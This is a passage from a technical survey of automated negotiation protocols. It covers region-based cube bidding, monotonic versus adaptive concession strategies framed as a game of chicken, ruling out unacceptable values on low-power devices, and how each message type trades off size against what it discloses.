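3. If one agent accepts, both continue inside the accepted cube with cubes of the next size down. If both accept, they take turns choosing which cube to use.
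4. If an agent runs out of proposals, they go back to larger cubes and try elsewhere. A limit agreed in advance keeps them from doing this for ever.
5. When they agree on a cube of the smallest size, they have a deal.

An agent judges a cube by drawing random offers from it and calculating the share that meets its current target utility. It accepts the cube if this share reaches a threshold. For the largest cubes, the researchers tested thresholds of 0.5, 2 and 10 per cent, so an agent starts by accepting regions that contain mostly bad offers, provided they include a few good ones. The threshold rises as the cubes shrink and reaches 100 per cent for the smallest.

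With ten issues, the agent draws 320 offers per cube, so a threshold of 0.5 per cent requires at least two of them to be good. This test is noisy, because if exactly 0.5 per cent of the offers in a cube are good, the agent will find two or more only about 48 per cent of the time.

Unlike a plain rejection, a request to move a cube guides the opponent towards good offers nearby. Suppose only one of the 320 offers is good enough, but a sample from the area around the cube contains two more. The agent can then send the direction from the centre of the cube towards the good offers. The opponent tries a new cube in that direction and proposes it if the cube is also good enough for the opponent.

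#### Results with ten issues

The experiments compared three ways of setting the target utility. A static agent always uses its reservation utility. A monotonic agent starts at 1 for each new cube size and only lowers its target from there. An adaptive agent also starts at 1, but raises its target again when the opponent accepts a cube or asks to move one.

With ten issues, most negotiations between closest-offer agents had failed on functions with many peaks. At suitable settings, the region-based protocol almost never failed on the same functions, whether the peaks were wide or narrow.

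| Agents | Distance to the frontier, wide peaks | Time | Distance to the frontier, narrow peaks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions, static | 0.32 | 4 s | 0.34 | 7 s |
| Regions, adaptive | 0.21 | 5 s | 0.28 | 11 s |
| Regions, monotonic | 0.14 | 45 s | 0.22 | 52 s |
| Closest offer | 0.46 | 55 s | not reported | not reported |

The figures for regions come from the best of 1,296 combinations of settings, and the distances and times sometimes come from different combinations. The closest-offer agents were not tuned this way, and they had deadlines of 10 to 20 turns, whereas the region agents typically took 60 to 70 rounds on narrow peaks.

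Tuning does not explain the difference in failures, though. For static agents on narrow peaks, the 648 combinations with at least two cube sizes and a starting threshold of 0.5 or 2 per cent produced only 25 failures in 19,440 negotiations. The threshold matters much more. At 10 per cent, about half of the negotiations failed, presumably because a large cube rarely contains that many good offers when the peaks are narrow.

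Lopez-Carmona and colleagues describe the deals as close to the Pareto frontier, which is fair for functions without local peaks, where the monotonic agents' average distance was 0.03. But at a distance of 0.22, each agent could be missing out on about 0.15 of utility. On rugged functions, the protocol is much better at reaching a deal than at reaching an efficient one.

#### The risk of bargaining hard

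Monotonic agents got the most efficient deals, and with ten issues an agent did best to be monotonic whatever its opponent did. With 20 issues and wide peaks, two monotonic agents usually failed to agree. The table gives the median utilities, with the row agent's first and failed negotiations counted as zero.

| | Opponent adaptive | Opponent monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| **Adaptive** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.6 |
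| **Monotonic** | 0.6, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken, because each agent does better by being monotonic only if the other is adaptive. If neither knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each is monotonic a third of the time, so both are monotonic in one negotiation out of nine. Each agent's expected payoff is then 0.4, less than the 0.5 it would get if both were always adaptive. With 20 issues and narrow peaks, every negotiation failed if either agent was monotonic, while pairs of adaptive agents failed less than 20 per cent of the time.

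### Telling the opponent what to avoid

An agent can also describe a region of offers it will never accept. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network*, propose this for sensors, drones and other low-power devices with little bandwidth. In one example, drones patrol for wildfires and negotiate over who covers which sector. A drone that lacks the power to climb to a certain sector can save time by telling the other drone that it can't get there.

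In one protocol, an agent sends one offer per turn and can also rule out one value of an issue. The opponent then stops making offers with that value. With ten issues of ten values each, ruling out one value eliminates a billion of the ten billion possible offers. If the two agents together rule out every value of an issue, no deal is possible and they can stop negotiating.

An agent can find such values by calculating upper limits on utility, as in branch and bound. Suppose the furniture seller's reservation utility is 0.60, or 117 points. With table 5, it can get at most 80 + 25 + 5 = 110 points, and with price level 0 at most 115, so it can rule out both. This eliminates 190 of the 1,000 offers, including 21 of the buyer's 34 best. The seller would also reject the other 13, but it can't exclude them by ruling out single values, because each value in them also appears in an offer it would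 accept.

The same difficulty arises whenever values depend on each other. A buyer with a reservation utility of 0.70 will refuse chair 8 with table 0 at any price. But it would accept chair 8 with table 3, or table 0 with chair 1, so it can't rule out either value on its own. The agents would need to send constraints on pairs or larger groups of values, and there are many more of those than single values.

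Vente and colleagues tested only additive functions, with five issues of five values each, and left nonlinear ones to future work. They ran over a million simulated negotiations with two simple strategies, one that proposes acceptable offers at random and one that proposes offers from best to worst. Sending constraints saved 75 messages on average, but the median saving was only eight, so a minority of very long negotiations account for much of the benefit.

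Agents that went down a list ended with the same utility as before in 82 per cent of cases, higher utility in 15 per cent and lower utility in 3 per cent. Agents that proposed at random gained utility about as often as they lost it.

The test cases favoured the method. To make the constraints matter, the researchers placed them on the values the opponent liked most, with up to 12 per agent out of 25 possible values. Agents whose limits rarely clash with the opponent's favourites would save less. The agents also ruled out only values that really were unacceptable. A seller that falsely ruled out low prices could steer the buyer away from them, and the protocol cannot detect this.

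### Comparison with several offers per turn

These messages differ in size, in what they disclose and in what an agent must know to write them. The table assumes ten issues and four bytes per number.

| Message | Size | What the recipient learns | What the sender must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three offers | 120 bytes | Three deals the sender likes | The utility of single offers |
| One region bid | 84 bytes | A minimum utility for every offer in a box | Its own constraints |
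| One cube | 40 bytes | Some offers in the cube are good for the sender | The utility of single offers |
| One offer and a ruled-out value | 48 bytes | One deal the sender likes and many it will never accept | An upper limit on utility for each value |

A cube takes no more data to send than a single offer, because the agents have already agreed on its size and need to send only its centre. The saving disappears if the negotiation takes many rounds. Sixty cubes take 2.4 kB, plus the requests to move them, while ten rounds of three offers take 1.2 kB. An agent would need about 210 kB to send a mediator all 2,530 region bids.

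Fujita and colleagues measure disclosure by the "revealed area", the number of offers that an agent's bids show to be above its threshold. A furniture buyer that bids for everything worth at least 150 points reveals 34 offers, or 90 if it lowers the threshold to 130. In their experiments with the basic bidding protocol, agents revealed a larger share of the outcome space as the number of issues grew. By comparison, Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues' agents each sent about 13 offers out of a million when k was 3. However, the opponent sees every offer, whereas region bids go only to the mediator.

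One remedy is to start with a high threshold and lower it only if the mediator finds no deal. Fujita and colleagues make the agent that has revealed less concede more. In each round, agent i lowers its threshold by

100 × (1 − Aᵢ/A),

where Aᵢ is its own revealed area and A is the total for all agents. If two agents have revealed 300 and 100 offers, they lower their thresholds by 25 and 75 points. The researchers reduce disclosure further by letting two representatives find a deal and asking the other agents only to agree or disagree. This doesn't help in a bilateral negotiation, where both agents would be representatives.

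Agents can also use cryptography to compare regions. In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026), a buyer's and a seller's agent encrypt their acceptable price ranges and jointly compute whether they overlap, learning nothing else. The test takes 120 milliseconds on a high-end device and raised the rate of successful negotiations by 8 per cent, because agents skipped those that could not succeed. It covers a single issue, but two boxes overlap if their ranges overlap on every issue, so the same test could in principle compare region bids. However, with 2,530 bids on each side, testing every pair on just one issue would take about nine days.

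An agent that rules out a value reveals what it would refuse even at its deadline, rather than what it wants now, as it would with an offer. This gives the opponent information about its reservation utility. An agent that sends a large cube discloses very little at first, since more than 99 per cent of the cube's offers may be unacceptable to it.

Region bids depend most on the form of the utility function, because the agent takes the edges of the box from its constraints. Cubes work with any function that the agent can evaluate. But like the closest-offer rule, they depend on how the values are numbered, and that numbering is arbitrary for chair models.

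Cubes also require many evaluations. With ten issues, an agent evaluates at least 320 offers in each round to check its own cube and another 320 to judge its opponent's, so 60 rounds take at least 38,400 evaluations, not counting the annealing. The trade-fair phone could make these in under a second, but the haulage firm would need almost 11 hours because each evaluation takes it one second.
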